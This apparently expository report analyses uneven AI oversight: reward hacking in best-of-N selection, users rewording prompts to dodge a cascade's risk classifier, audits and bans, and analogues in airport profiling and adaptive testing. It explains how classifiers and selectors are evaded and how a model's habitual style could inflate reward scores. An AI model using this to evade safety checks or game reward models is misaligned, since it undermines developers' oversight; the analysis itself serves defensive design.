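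The model has more direct influence than the user because it writes every answer. It normally writes them independently, so it can't adjust one answer in response to the others, but a consistent habit would affect them all. If the model always wrote in a style that the reward model scores highly, its scores could be high and close together, as in the third row of the table, and the method would then apply little caution. Training against a reward model could create such a habit.

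To save time, Hsu and colleagues suggest that a small program could predict κ from a numerical representation of the prompt before the model writes any answers. This would give users more influence over the level of caution, which would then depend directly on the prompt's wording, as the amount of computation does in the scheme from Zhai and colleagues described earlier.

### Setting a minimum level of caution

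A developer could set a minimum value for α, such as 1.5. In the third row of the example, this would reduce the advantage of an answer scoring 0.95 over one scoring 0.50 from about 33 times to 3.5 times. A prompt or model that produced tightly grouped scores would then gain much less. But the minimum would also apply to honest prompts where the top-scoring answer really is the best, and it would lower quality there.

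Huang and colleagues tested a fully pessimistic rule rather than a minimum, but their results give an idea of how much accuracy a minimum might lose. The table shows how much each rule changed Mistral-7B's accuracy, as a percentage of its accuracy without selection. Best-of-N used 8,192 answers per prompt.

| Reward model | GSM8K, best-of-N | GSM8K, pessimistic | Competition math, best-of-N | Competition math, pessimistic |
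|---|---|---|---|---|
| OASST | −12.1% | +4.2% | −20.1% | +10.3% |
| Gemma-RM | +22.5% | +25.4% | +47.5% | +46.2% |
| Llama-RM | +58.3% | +57.3% | +133.1% | +129.6% |
| ARMO-RM | +63.7% | +53.2% | +102.1% | +91.4% |

With OASST, the weakest of the four reward models here, pessimism turned a loss into a gain. With ARMO-RM, it reduced the improvement on GSM8K by about ten points. The margins of error on competition math are roughly 7 to 12 points, so the differences there are less certain, except for OASST. Huang and colleagues also chose the best β for each case, so a developer who had to choose β in advance would probably do somewhat worse.

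So a minimum level of caution is worth most when the reward model is poor, and a developer who knew that would do better to replace the reward model. A minimum is easier to justify when the reward model works well on ordinary prompts but may fail on prompts designed to mislead it. But *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) shows that a system's vulnerability depends not only on how close it stays to the model's ordinary behavior, but also on which answers the reward model scores wrongly. If the model often writes an answer that the reward model overrates, staying close to its usual behavior won't prevent that answer from being selected.

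### Pooling the setting across prompts

A developer can instead use one setting for all prompts, so that no single prompt can change it. *HedgeTune*, from Khalaf and colleagues, does this for best-of-N and soft best-of-N. The developer scores a set of answers with both the reward model and a stronger, more reliable judge, then finds the setting beyond which relying more on the reward model would stop improving true quality. For soft best-of-N, this is the point where the reward model's ranking no longer correlates with true quality among the answers the rule picks. In a simulation where the reward model was wrong only about the 5% of answers it scored highest, a tuned soft rule achieved about 10% higher true quality than best-of-N with about 50 or more samples.

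A pooled setting loses any gain from adapting to each prompt. In Hsu and colleagues' test on 500 open-ended prompts, κ varied widely, so they argue against a single level of caution. The developer also needs the more reliable scores and has to retune the rule if users start sending different kinds of prompts.

Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking...*, found mixed results from pooling in simulated robots. Their system samples several movements, predicts the result of each in a physics simulator, and picks the one with the best combined score for safety and progress. They added errors to the simulator, then fitted one pair of weights for safety and progress across tasks. When the simulated arm responded too strongly, the pooled weights raised safe completion from 34 to 43 out of 50 attempts in one group of tasks involving people. Over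 57 tasks not used for fitting, safe completion barely changed, from 52.3% to 53.9%. When the arm responded too weakly, the pooled weights reduced both safety and completion.

A developer could also combine the two approaches by averaging each prompt's κ with a pooled value. If the pooled value is 0.5, equal weighting raises κ in the third row of the example from 0.10 to 0.30, and α from 1.17 to about 1.38. This would make the estimate less noisy when there are few samples and halve the effect of any one prompt on κ. Hsu and colleagues did not test this combination.

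### Using a signal other than the scores

None of these repairs identifies which high scores are wrong. Khattar and colleagues had the robot choose only among movements that the simulator predicted would be safe. As the number of candidates rose from 5 to 75, the number of times the robot still chose an unsafe movement rose from 95 to 161. With more candidates, there were more chances for an unsafe one to look safe in the faulty simulator and also score well.

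Yu and colleagues add a second signal by training a small network on typical answers to predict the reward model's internal activations. If the prediction is far off, the new answer is probably unlike the typical ones, and the system subtracts a penalty from its score. This moved the laundry answer from first place to 996th. It also raised accuracy on GSM8K at N = 512 from 71.5% to 81.1%, and on BigBench-Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks unlike the ones used to train the network, from 1.7% to 11.0%. Ignoring the reward model and picking the most familiar answer did better on BigBench-Hard, at 22.1%.

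The penalty depends on each answer separately, so grouping the other scores together doesn't reduce it. But a model could still avoid the penalty by writing overrated answers in a familiar style.

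## Users who change how a prompt looks: what disguise costs and gains

Users can often avoid a cascade's high-effort check by rewording a prompt to lower its risk score. Whether they benefit depends on how much work the rewording takes, how much of the request survives, and what they lose if the disguise fails. Researchers have studied the same trade-off in school admissions, lending and hiring.

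### Why a designer who expects gaming raises the bar

In the game from Hardt and colleagues, Jury, the designer, needs a rule that still gives the right decisions once Contestant has responded to it. Braverman and Garg give an example with a single score in *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* (2020). Applicants who score 50 or more are qualified, so a threshold of 50 would be perfect if nobody could change their score. But suppose applicants can raise their scores, and acceptance is worth just enough to them that they will make the effort to gain up to 2 points. With the threshold at 50, unqualified applicants who start at 48 or above get in. If the designer moves the threshold to 52, everyone who starts at 50 or above will still reach it and nobody who starts below 50 will, so the decisions are perfect again.

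Qualified applicants who score between 50 and 52 now have to inflate their scores to be accepted, which they otherwise wouldn't need to do. Someone who starts at 50 gains nothing overall, because the inflation costs as much as acceptance is worth, and someone who refuses to inflate their score is rejected. In *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, Milli, Miller and colleagues (2018) call the average cost of acceptance for qualified people the "social burden." They proved that, for a broad class of costs, any threshold that is more accurate than the ordinary one also increases this burden. A designer could compromise with a threshold of 51, which would let in unqualified applicants from 49 up, but qualified applicants would need to inflate their scores less. They also show that the burden can fall more heavily on disadvantaged groups, and that the gap grows as the designer pursues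 accuracy.

How far the bar has to move depends on the cost of changing a feature. *Mistake, Manipulation and Margin Guarantees in Online Strategic Classification* (Shen, Ho-Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) works this out for classifiers that add up weighted features, when a change costs c times its size and acceptance is worth 2. People change their features exactly when they start below the bar but within a distance of 2/c. Halving c doubles the width of this band, which grows to cover everyone below the bar as c approaches zero.

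### From admission to a lighter check

In oversight, the favorable decision is a lighter check, and the feature is whatever the allocation signal measures, usually something about the wording. Suppose a cascade escalates prompts with risk scores above 0.8, and its developer expects that users can lower a score by 0.2. To catch disguised prompts, the developer must escalate everything above 0.6. Honest users whose prompts score between 0.6 and 0.8 then have them escalated too, unless they reword them to score lower.

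Those honest users are usually harmed less than the applicants in the example. In Anthropic's cascade, the second check clears most of the screen's false alarms, and users may not notice that it ran. The developer bears most of the burden, because it has to run the extra computation. The burden shifts to honest users when the second check is also wrong, or when a high score leads directly to a refusal or a weaker model.

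A designer can also be unable to raise a threshold far enough. *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (Ebrahimi and Franceschetti, 2026) describes a feature with a maximum value. Qualified people already have the maximum, and unqualified people gain more from being accepted than they lose by faking it, so no threshold separates the two groups. Without a maximum, the designer could set the threshold so high that only people who started with a higher value would find it worth reaching. Risk scores have the same limitation. Ordinary harmless prompts already score near zero, so if a disguised request also scores near zero, the developer can't catch it by requiring an even lower score.

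### Where prompts differ from applications

Most of this theory assumes that changing a feature takes effort, but rewording a prompt takes almost none. Freelancer.com, a freelance job site, removed the effort of tailoring a cover letter in April 2023, when it gave some workers a button that wrote one to fit the job post. *Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025) estimates that using the button made letters 1.31 standard deviations more tailored to the job. After the launch, the correlation between tailoring and getting a callback fell by 52%. It also fell for letters written without the tool, because employers couldn't tell which were which, so people who still wrote their own letters got less credit for doing so.

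In *Making Talk Cheap*, a study of coding jobs on the same site, Galdin and Silbert (2025) report that employers had previously valued one standard deviation of extra tailoring as much as a $26 lower bid. In their model, tailored letters were informative because able workers could write them with less effort. When they simulated a market in which letters carried no information, employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. Cui and colleagues found no change in total hiring or wages after the real launch, though they call that result preliminary.

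Users may be able to game a rule without knowing it. In *How Strategic Agents Respond*, Xie, Rauch and Zhang (2025) simulated people following advice from GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 or GPT-5, with 1,000 people in each of five settings, including loan applications and law school admissions. The chatbots did not see the decision rule, but on average their advice raised people's scores about as much as the theoretical best response, or more. However, it is common knowledge that lenders like high incomes and low debts, and it is probably harder to guess what lowers a particular safety classifier's score.

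The number of possible disguises also matters. *Learnability Gaps of Strategic Classification* (Cohen, Mansour and colleagues, 2024) studies how hard it is to learn a good classifier when each person can switch to any of up to k other sets of features. If the learner can see the original features, the difficulty grows only with the logarithm of k, so going from a thousand disguises to a million roughly doubles that factor. If the learner sees only the disguised features and has to make decisions while learning, the worst-case number of mistakes grows in proportion to k, so the same change multiplies it by a thousand. With no limit on k, even some very simple rules become impossible to learn. A prompt can be reworded in an enormous number of ways, and a developer often sees only the final version. But these are worst-case results, and a classifier that recognizes meaning can treat many rewordings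 alike.

Besides taking effort to type, a disguise may spoil the request. Hardt and colleagues give the example of a spammer whose message contains a link to malware. Deleting the link would make the message look better but defeat its purpose. They tested this idea on spam reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian social network, setting the cost of each change to roughly match the revenue a spammer would lose by making it. Their classifier beat a standard one even when there was little gaming and the cost estimates were somewhat wrong.

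A user who makes a harmful request vague enough to look harmless may get a vague answer. How much protection this gives depends on how often the low-effort check lets harmful requests through. Suppose, with illustrative numbers, that for one kind of harmful request the high-effort check lets through 5% and the low-effort check lets through 60%. If a full answer is worth 100 to the user, an undisguised request, which gets the high-effort check, is worth 5 on average. A disguised request, which gets the low-effort check, is worth 60 if the answer stays just as useful and 30 if the disguise removes half its value. Disguise stops helping the user only when it removes about 92% of the answer's value. If the low-effort check let through just 10%, losing half the value would be enough.

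Harmful content disguised in the prompt may also reappear in the answer, where a later check can find it, as with the scattered requests that Cunningham and colleagues studied.

### Adding the risk of detection

In the models so far, the designer can respond to gaming only by changing the classifier. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti also let the designer check whether features are genuine. Their example is a lender that scores applicants on three features. Applicants can actually increase their income or just overstate it. They can earn a credential but can't forge it. They can misreport their assets but have no honest way to increase them.

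The lender adds up the features, each multiplied by a weight w, and accepts applicants whose total reaches a threshold. An applicant falls short by g₀. If one unit of faking costs c, then making up the whole shortfall by faking one feature costs g₀·c/w. The lender detects a fake on that feature with probability p. Detection leaves the applicant worse off than acceptance by an amount Δ, which consists of the lost acceptance plus any penalty. The full price of faking is therefore

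g₀·c/w + p·Δ

The applicant compares this price with the cost of the cheapest honest route, or with the value of acceptance if every honest route costs more than that. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti call the amount that faking saves, before counting the risk of detection, the *rent*, D:

D = min(cost of the honest route, value of acceptance) − g₀·c/w

Auditing a feature deters people from faking it when

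p·Δ ≥ D

In the example, the shortfall and all the weights are 1. Acceptance is worth 1, rejection 0 and detection −1, so Δ is 2.

| Way to make up the shortfall | Cost before detection risk | Price with 5% detection | Price with 40% detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Increase income | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Earn the credential | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Inflate income | 0.3 | 0.4 | 1.1 |
| Misreport assets | 0.2 | 0.3 | 1.0 |

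The applicant misreports assets when the detection rate is 5%, but earns the credential when it is 40%. Lower rates of 20% for assets and 15% for income are enough, because the rent is 0.4 on assets and 0.3 on income.

This depends on having an honest alternative, which someone who wants help with an attack usually lacks. If the applicant also lacked one, the rent on assets would be the full value of acceptance minus the cost of faking, or 0.8, and the lender would need 40% detection instead of 20%. The applicant would then give up rather than improve.

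The formula also shows how a classifier creates an incentive to game it. Doubling a feature's weight halves the effort needed to make up the shortfall by faking that feature. Without audits, a designer can respond only by giving easily faked features little weight, which hurts honest people for whom those features are informative. Enough auditing lets the designer keep using them.

### Why some gaming remains and more auditing can do harm

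People differ in how much they lose (Δ) when an audit catches them. If the rent is 0.4, a detection rate of 20% deters everyone with a Δ of at least 2, but someone who loses only the acceptance, with a Δ of 1, won't stop until the rate reaches 40%. Doubling the audits to deter this last group may not be worthwhile. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti show that the best uniform rate is generally the one where the value of deterring a few more people equals the cost of the extra audits, so some gaming doesn't mean that the audits have failed.

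Spreading audits across features gets harder when people can fake in several ways. Suppose some people can fake features A or B, others B or C, and others A or C, and the lender has only enough audits to deter faking on two features. Auditing A and B stops only the people who are limited to those two, because the others switch to C. The lender has to find the combination of features that stops as many people as possible from faking anything. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti proved that this is NP-hard in general, which means that no known method solves every large case efficiently. Their proof treats each feature as a point and each kind of person as a line between two points. The lender must then choose a fixed number of points with as many lines as possible between them, which is a known hard problem.

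The problem is hard when routes overlap and the number of audits has a fixed limit. If the lender can buy as many audits as it wants at a set price each, it can efficiently find the best way to deter gaming. It can also solve the problem exactly under a fixed limit if there are only a few features to audit. Chat services often have a fixed review capacity and users who can disguise a request in many ways, so they are likely to face the harder version.

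Auditing more can also do harm, because audits sometimes accuse honest people. In a simplified version of the model, an audit rate p catches a gamer with probability p and wrongly flags an honest person with probability αp. Suppose α is 0.2, acceptance is worth 1, faking costs 0.4 and Δ is 6 for everyone. An audit rate of 10% deters all gaming and wrongly flags 2% of honest people. A rate of 50% deters no more gaming but wrongly flags 10%. Above about 83%, the risk of a false accusation outweighs the value of acceptance, so honest people stop applying. When gamers differ, the best rate is less clear, but auditing beyond some rate can still do more harm than good. In one simulation with varied applicants, the lender's payoff peaked at an audit rate of about 80% and overall welfare at about 75%.

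A lender can deter the same person with frequent audits and mild penalties or with rare audits and severe ones, because only p·Δ matters to that person. Audits cost the lender money, while the extra harm from a severe penalty falls on the people the lender wrongly accuses. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti therefore predict that a company that doesn't bear this harm will choose the most severe penalty allowed and audit as little as possible. Someone weighing everyone's interests would audit more and set milder penalties.

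### What a chat service can take away

A lender can check a claimed income against a payslip, but a reviewer of chats usually has only the conversation. That doesn't show whether the user reworded a prompt to hide a harmful purpose or to correct a classifier's mistake, as the nurse did in the earlier example. Audits of prompts are therefore likely to miss more gaming and falsely accuse more people than a lender's audits.

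The model also assumes that people know the detection rates and act only once. Chat users usually know neither the rates nor how closely a given prompt was checked, but they can try again. Finally, the model assumes that the chance of detection depends on which features someone fakes, not on how much they fake each one. If small fakes are harder to detect, people may do better by faking several features slightly.

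The penalty for getting caught is another weak point. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) lists warnings, suspensions and terminations as possible responses to violations, and reports 1.45 million banned accounts in the second half of 2025. How much a ban deters someone depends partly on the price of a new account. The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* (2025) tracks what vendors charge to get a fake account through a phone check. The average over a year was $0.26 in the United States, $0.10 in the United Kingdom and $4.93 in Japan, where SIM cards cost more and buyers need photo ID. These figures are only a rough guide to the price of a new chat account, because the announcement gives no price for chat services and some purchased verifications fail.

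Suppose a harmful answer is worth $10 to a user, disguising the request costs nothing, and there is no honest way to get the answer. The table applies the condition p·Δ ≥ D to three possible losses.

| Loss on top of any blocked answer | Detection needed if the check blocks the answer | Detection needed if the check comes after the answer |
|---|---|---|
| $0.26 | About 97% | No rate is enough |
| $4.93 | About 67% | No rate is enough |
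| $100 | About 9% | 10% |

A user loses the $10 as well as the account when a check blocks the answer, but keeps the answer when the review happens the next day, so Δ is then only the penalty. Later review hardly deters people with disposable accounts, though it can still help the developer find attacks and improve its classifiers.

A ban may even hurt an honest user more than someone who games the system, because a person who has spent a year building up work in a paid account loses more than a person who bought an account that morning. Anthropic limits this loss by letting users banned for violating its usage policy export their data, and it also lets them appeal.

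Anthropic received about 52,000 appeals in the second half of 2025 and overturned about 1,700 bans, which is 3.3% of the appeals and 0.12% of the bans in that period. These numbers don't give the rate of false accusations. The company also bans accounts for reasons unrelated to prompts, such as signing up from an unsupported location. Some wrongly banned users may never appeal, and reviewers may reject some valid appeals.

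### Signals that are costly to fake

After the cover-letter tool arrived, employers on Freelancer.com paid more attention to workers' records on the site. Cui and colleagues found that the correlation between callbacks and a worker's reputation score rose by 22%. A chat service can similarly consider how long an account has existed and how its owner has used it. Building a harmless record takes time, and a ban destroys it, so this signal also increases Δ. But it puts newcomers at a disadvantage. Cui and colleagues suggest that the shift toward reputation may have done the same to new freelancers. Checking established accounts much more lightly also gives people a reason to buy or steal them.

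Identity checks are harder to pass repeatedly than phone checks. Anthropic asks some individuals for a physical government-issued photo ID and may ask for a live selfie, and it asks organizations for details such as their legal name. These checks deter misuse mainly by making a banned account harder to replace, so that a ban costs the user more than a few cents. They don't reveal what a user intends to do with an answer. Honest users give up some privacy, and people without a suitable document may lose access.

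The answer is hard to disguise for a different reason, since it has to contain the information the user wants. The user can ask for it in coded language, but then has to decode it, and the model may make mistakes when writing that way. A harmless user has no such information to hide, so checking the answer adds little burden for that user unless the check is wrong.

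## Learning the rule by repeated trials: airport screening and adaptive tests

Users who don't know an allocation rule can try many times and learn from what happens. Researchers have studied this kind of learning in two older systems: the secret profile that US airports used to choose passengers for extra searches, and computerized tests that choose each question based on earlier answers.

### Finding out who gets searched

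In 1999, the US Federal Aviation Administration deployed the Computer Assisted Passenger Screening system (CAPS). CAPS compared data on each passenger with a secret profile and computed a "threat index." The highest-scoring few percent of passengers on each flight got extra scrutiny, along with a small share picked at random.

Chakrabarti and Strauss (2002) argued in *Carnival Booth* that keeping the profile secret gave little protection, because passengers could tell whether the system had selected them. A terrorist group could send its members on ordinary trips, carrying nothing illegal, and see which of them were never selected. It could then choose one of those members for an attack.

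In their model, the airport can give 8% of passengers an extra search. They assume that an extra search catches an attacker 75% of the time and ordinary screening 25% of the time. CAPS picks 2% of passengers at random and uses the profile for the other 6%. If the profile flags the attacker with probability C, the chance of catching the attacker is

0.75(0.02 + C) + 0.25(0.98 − C) = 0.26 + 0.5C

If the airport picks all 8% at random instead, the chance is 29%. The profile therefore does better than random selection only when C is above 6%. Each trip without a flag makes a low C more likely. As the number of such trips grows, C approaches zero and the chance of catching the attacker falls to 26%. (Chakrabarti and Strauss call this four points worse than random selection, but their own figures give three.)

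The real distribution of threat scores was unknown, so the simulations used several, with 7,000 attacks for each setting. In one, terrorists averaged 50 out of 100 and other passengers 30. In another, with a much better profile, the averages were 70 and 20. The standard deviation was 20 in both. CAPS did worse than random selection once the group required four trips without a flag before an attack, and the profile was useless by six trips.

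The better profile made little difference to this result. If the airport flags the top 6% of passengers, the weaker profile misses roughly 70% of the group's members and the better one misses 17%. The group therefore has to test more people under the better profile, but that profile doesn't help against the person the group eventually picks. If the group didn't test at all, the formula above implies that the airport would catch its attacker about 40% of the time with the weaker profile and 67% with the better one. Testing removes almost all of that advantage. Testing doesn't help the group against purely random selection, because the result of one trip doesn't help predict the next.

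A group needs only one member whom the profile misses. If the profile flags each of four people independently with probability 0.5, it flags all four with probability 0.5⁴, or about 6%, and misses at least one with probability of about 94%. The table gives the same calculation for other cases.

| Chance of flagging each person | Misses at least one of 4 | Misses at least one of 10 |
|---|---|---|
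| 50% | 94% | 99.9% |
| 80% | 59% | 89% |
| 95% | 19% | 40% |

These numbers hold only if each person's rating is independent of the others'. If the system recognized that the four people were connected and gave them all the same rating, the chance of missing at least one would be 50%, no matter how many people the group sent.

### When testing discourages an attack

Martonosi and Barnett (2006), in *How Effective Is Security Screening of Airline Passengers?*, replied that a test can also bring bad news. In their model, C is again the chance that the profile flags an attacker, and r is the chance that someone without a flag gets an extra search at random. Ordinary screening catches an attacker with probability p₁ and the extra search with probability p₂. An attack succeeds with probability

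(1 − C)(1 − r)(1 − p₁) + [C + (1 − C)r](1 − p₂)

The first term covers attackers who get only ordinary screening, and the second covers those who get the extra search. Attackers go ahead only if they think their chance of success is at least T.

In their example, a lone attacker wants at least a 25% chance of success. Ordinary screening catches 20% of attackers, and the extra search catches 85%. The profile has a 60% chance of flagging this attacker, and there are no random searches. Without a test trip, the chance of success is 0.4 × 80% + 0.6 × 15%, or 41%, so the attacker goes ahead. With a test trip, there is a 60% chance that the attacker is flagged, learns that the real chance of success is only 15%, and gives up. Otherwise the attacker goes ahead with an 80% chance of success. Overall, testing cuts the chance of a successful attack from 41% to 32%.

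With these numbers, the result holds only for someone working alone. If two people can test the system and the profile rates them independently, it misses at least one of them 64% of the time, and the chance of a successful attack rises to 51%. With four people, that chance is 70%. Martonosi and Barnett note that testing can discourage groups too, most clearly when the profile flags nearly everyone. If it flags each member 90% of the time and the extra search catches an attacker 80% of the time, an attack without testing succeeds 26% of the time, while a group of three that tests first succeeds only 22% of the time. They also question whether groups are as large, and their members' ratings as independent, as Chakrabarti and Strauss assume.

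The model also shows when profiling is worth having. If random searches are rare, the chance of stopping an attack is approximately

p₁ + C(p₂ − p₁)

The profile contributes only the second term. It helps most when the extra search is much better than ordinary screening and attackers can't easily find someone the profile misses. It adds nothing if either condition fails completely.

Improving ordinary screening usually helps more than improving the profile. Since the extra search includes ordinary screening, improving ordinary screening by one percentage point may raise both p₁ and p₂ by a point, and so the chance of stopping an attack by a point. Martonosi and Barnett guess that C is 50%, p₁ is 20% and p₂ is 50%, which gives a 35% chance of stopping an attack. Raising that to 40% would take either five more points of ordinary detection or about 17 more points of accuracy in the profile.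 Chakrabarti and Strauss reached a similar conclusion. In their model, improving ordinary screening from 25% to 40% raised the catch rate under random selection from 29% to 42.8%.

Deterrence can make improvements in screening more valuable. Martonosi and Barnett suppose that each group attacks only if its chance of success reaches some minimum, and that these minimums are spread evenly between 25% and 75%. Raising the chance of stopping an attack from 35% to 40% then lowers the overall chance of a successful attack from 52% to 42%, because some groups no longer try. They stress that nobody knows the real values, so these figures are illustrations, not estimates.

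### How an adaptive test chooses questions

A computerized adaptive test gives harder questions to people who answer correctly and easier ones to people who don't. Han and Huh, in *Components of the item selection algorithm in computerized adaptive testing*, describe a loop: the computer estimates the person's ability from the answers so far, checks whether the test should end, and otherwise picks another question. In one common model, a person of ability θ answers correctly with probability

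P = 1/(1 + e^(−1.7a(θ − b)))

Here b is the question's difficulty, and a measures how sharply the question separates people above that level from people below it. A question's *information* is (1.7a)²P(1 − P), which is highest when the person has a 50% chance of answering correctly, because we learn little from an answer that is easy to predict.

The simplest rule picks whichever unused question has the most information at the current estimate of ability. This makes a short test precise, but it uses some questions constantly and others never. Han and Huh give an example with four questions, one of which has low discrimination (a = 0.5). The computer never picks that question because at least one of the others provides more information at every ability level from −3 to 3.

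An adaptive test resembles uneven oversight because it has a limited number of questions and uses earlier answers to choose the ones that should reveal the most. Test takers can exploit this in two ways. They can learn which questions the computer tends to pick, or they can change their answers to influence what it picks next.

### Memorized questions

In 1994, the test-preparation company Kaplan demonstrated the first weakness on the Graduate Record Examination (GRE), a test for admission to graduate school. The Educational Testing Service (ETS) ran a computerized version almost every day and reused questions. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Electronic Grad School Test Challenged* (1994), 20 Kaplan employees each took the test once and remembered what they could. Together they collected 70% to 80% of the questions. Kaplan's GRE director said nobody had told them to concentrate on particular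 parts, because the company wanted to copy what friends could do by talking to each other.

So few people could collect so many questions because the tests reused them. If a question appears on a share x of tests, the chance that at least one of 20 people sees it is 1 − (1 − x)²⁰. That is 64% for a question on 5% of tests and 99% for one on 20% of tests. The questions that appear most often are the easiest to collect and also the most useful to know, because later test takers are most likely to get them.

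ETS suspended the computerized test for a week and said it would show each question to a smaller share of students. Its president, Nancy Cole, said there was no evidence that anyone's results had been compromised, and pointed out that coaching companies had a commercial reason to oppose computerized testing. But according to FairTest's *ETS and Test Cheating*, Cole later acknowledged in a deposition that one or two good memorizers could have given a later test taker a substantial advantage. FairTest is an advocacy group that had raised concerns about computerized exams.

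ETS also sued Kaplan, which settled by paying $150,000 and agreeing not to memorize and reproduce ETS questions again (Viadero, 1998, *ETS Settles Lawsuit Against Kaplan Over Alleged Misuse of Test Questions*). Viadero gives the number of test takers as 22. A settlement like this can restrain a company but doesn't stop students from comparing notes.

### Deliberate mistakes

The second weakness arises when an adaptive test lets people go back and change their answers. In 1993, the statistician Howard Wainer pointed out that someone could answer every question wrong on purpose so that the computer would choose easy questions, then correct the answers before finishing. This became known as the Wainer strategy.

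Studies disagree about who gains from the strategy. Gershon and Bergstrom (1995), in *CAT and Test-Wiseness*, considered a 30-question test with unlimited review and found a gain of at most 0.2 logits, and only for less able people. A logit is a unit of ability, and a gain of 0.2 would raise a 50% chance of answering a question correctly to about 55%. Able people lost because answering every easy question correctly didn't earn a high enough score. One slip could also lower a score by more than the strategy raised it.

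In *Comparison of Algorithms that Allow Item Review in Computerized Adaptive Testing*, Cui, Liu and colleagues (2018) simulated 10,000 people and found almost the opposite, with able people tending to gain and less able people tending to lose. A difference in scoring probably explains much of this. Cui and colleagues gave everyone who answered every question correctly an ability score 3.5 standard deviations above average, however easy the questions were.

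Evidence from real test takers is also mixed. In *Can Examinees Use a Review Option to Obtain Positively Biased Ability Estimates*, Vispoel, Rocklin and colleagues (1999) used simulations and live tests, and found that the strategy raised some scores and lowered others. The outcome depended partly on the scoring method, the person's ability and how well they carried out the strategy. The strategy is therefore risky for the individual, but it can still do a lot of damage to the test, as the simulation by Cui and colleagues shows. Errors and gains in the table are in standard deviations of ability.

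| Review allowed | Typical error in scores | Average gain |
|---|---|---|
| None, with honest answers | 0.22 | 0.00 |
| Unlimited, with the Wainer strategy | 0.87 | 0.13 |
| Only within each half of the test, with the Wainer strategy | 0.36 | −0.01 |
| Only within blocks of five questions, with the Wainer strategy | 0.23 | 0.00 |

Large gains and losses partly canceled out, so the average gain was only 0.13, but the typical error was four times as large as normal. Answering at random and correcting the answers later worked about as well as answering wrong on purpose, with an average gain of 0.21. This takes less effort, and a person could do it without knowing the strategy exists.

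Letting people review their answers in blocks of five worked because they could mislead the computer for only a few questions. After that, the computer used the corrected answers and went back to choosing suitable questions. Honest people, who like to be able to fix mistakes, still got most of the benefit of review.

Blocks did less against the *Kingsbury strategy*, in which a person takes an easier next question as a hint that their last answer was wrong, and changes that answer. The average gain was about 0.05 with or without blocks. The gain is small partly because the hint rules out only one possible answer, and because people find it hard to judge small differences in difficulty. But the computer's choice of next question still reveals information about the last answer, much as an extra search at an airport reveals something about the profile to a passenger.

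### Limiting how often each question appears

Adding questions seems the obvious defense against memorization. The Daily Pennsylvanian's *ETS postpones changes to GRE format until 1999* (1995) reported that ETS planned to add hundreds of questions and more pools to draw them from. But a larger pool does little if the computer keeps picking the same favorites. Chen, Ankenmann and Spray (1999), in *Exploring the Relationship Between Item Exposure Rate and Test Overlap Rate*, showed that for a test of k questions drawn from a pool of n, the average share of questions that two tests have in common is approximately

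k/n + (n/k)S²

S² is the variance of the questions' exposure rates, where an exposure rate is the share of tests on which a question appears. If every question appeared equally often, S² would be zero and only k/n would remain. In one cited simulation of a 30-question test, doubling the pool from 360 to 720 questions halved k/n, but the overlap fell only from 37% to 34%.

*Exposure control* limits how often the computer uses its favorites. Stocking (1993), in *Controlling Item Exposure Rates in a Realistic Adaptive Testing Paradigm CAT*, compared simple random selection with a method that Sympson and Hetter had proposed in 1985, and extended the latter to more complex tests. The Sympson-Hetter method separates selecting a question from showing it:

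P(shown) = P(selected) × P(shown if selected)

The test developer can't easily change how often a question is the best choice, but can set the last term. Georgiadou, Triantafillou and Economides (2007), in *A Review of Item Exposure Control Strategies for Computerized Adaptive Testing*, describe the procedure:

1. Choose a maximum exposure rate, such as 20%.
2. Simulate many tests with a typical mix of abilities, and record how often the computer selects each question.
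3. Give each question a probability of being shown if selected. A question that the computer selects on 60% of tests gets a probability of one third, since 60% × 1/3 = 20%. One that it selects on less than 20% of tests can keep a probability of 1.
4. Repeat the simulation until the probabilities settle, because holding back one question makes the computer select others more often.
5. In a real test, draw a random number between 0 and 1 each time the computer selects a question. If the number is no higher than that question's probability, show it. Otherwise set it aside for that person and consider the next best one.

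Exposure control worked much better than enlarging the pool. In a simulation of a 20-question test with a pool of 360, Chen and colleagues report an average overlap of about 30% without exposure control and under 10% with a 20% limit. Even choosing questions at random would give 5.6%.

An overall limit can still leave some people exposed to the same questions. Suppose the computer selects a hard question for all of the most able fifth of test takers and nobody else. Its exposure rate of 20% satisfies the limit, but an able person who has talked to another able person will already know it. In *A New Method of Controlling Item Exposure in Computerized Adaptive Testing*, Lewis and Stocking (1995) controlled exposure separately at each level of ability. If the limit is 20% at every level, the computer can show this question to only a fifth of the most able group.

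Exposure control reduces precision because it holds back questions that the computer has calculated to be the most informative available. Georgiadou and colleagues describe a comparison of five methods in which control by ability level kept closest to the target rates and produced the least overlap, but lost some precision, especially for people of very high or very low ability. In other comparisons they reviewed, looser methods lost little precision. They don't give figures for these losses.

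The information formula gives a rough estimate of how much precision is lost. The error in a score is inversely proportional to the square root of the total information, so if the replacement questions carry 10% less information on average, the error grows by about 5%. Making up the difference would take about 11% more questions, or three or four extra on a 30-question test.

### Whether hiding the rule helps

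Airports and test companies both relied on secrecy, but a theoretical result suggests that secrecy can backfire even when nobody leaks anything. *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (Shao, Xie and Yang, 2025) studies a decision-maker who judges people one at a time and can revise the classifier after each mistake. In the open version, everyone sees the current classifier before changing their features. In the hidden version, people know only the earlier classifiers and respond to a weighted average of them. A classifier's weight in that average shrinks by a factor of γ, a number between 0 and 1, with each step back in time.

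In some settings, hiding the classifier multiplies the worst-case number of mistakes by roughly 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 if γ is 0.9 and 100 if γ is 0.99. In other settings, hiding it multiplies the worst-case mistakes by the largest number of different starting points from which people can end up looking the same.

The first factor comes from people responding to an outdated rule. Suppose applicants can submit one of two documents, and the decision-maker realizes it has been rewarding the wrong one. If it announces the new rule, qualified applicants switch immediately. If it doesn't, they keep submitting the old document until the new rule outweighs the old one in their average, and the decision-maker wrongly rejects them in the meantime.

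The second factor comes from lost information. People who know they can't meet the rule have no reason to change anything, so the decision-maker sees their real features and can learn from its mistakes. People who have to guess may change their features anyway, so several kinds of applicants may look alike, and the decision-maker can't tell which kind it has misjudged.

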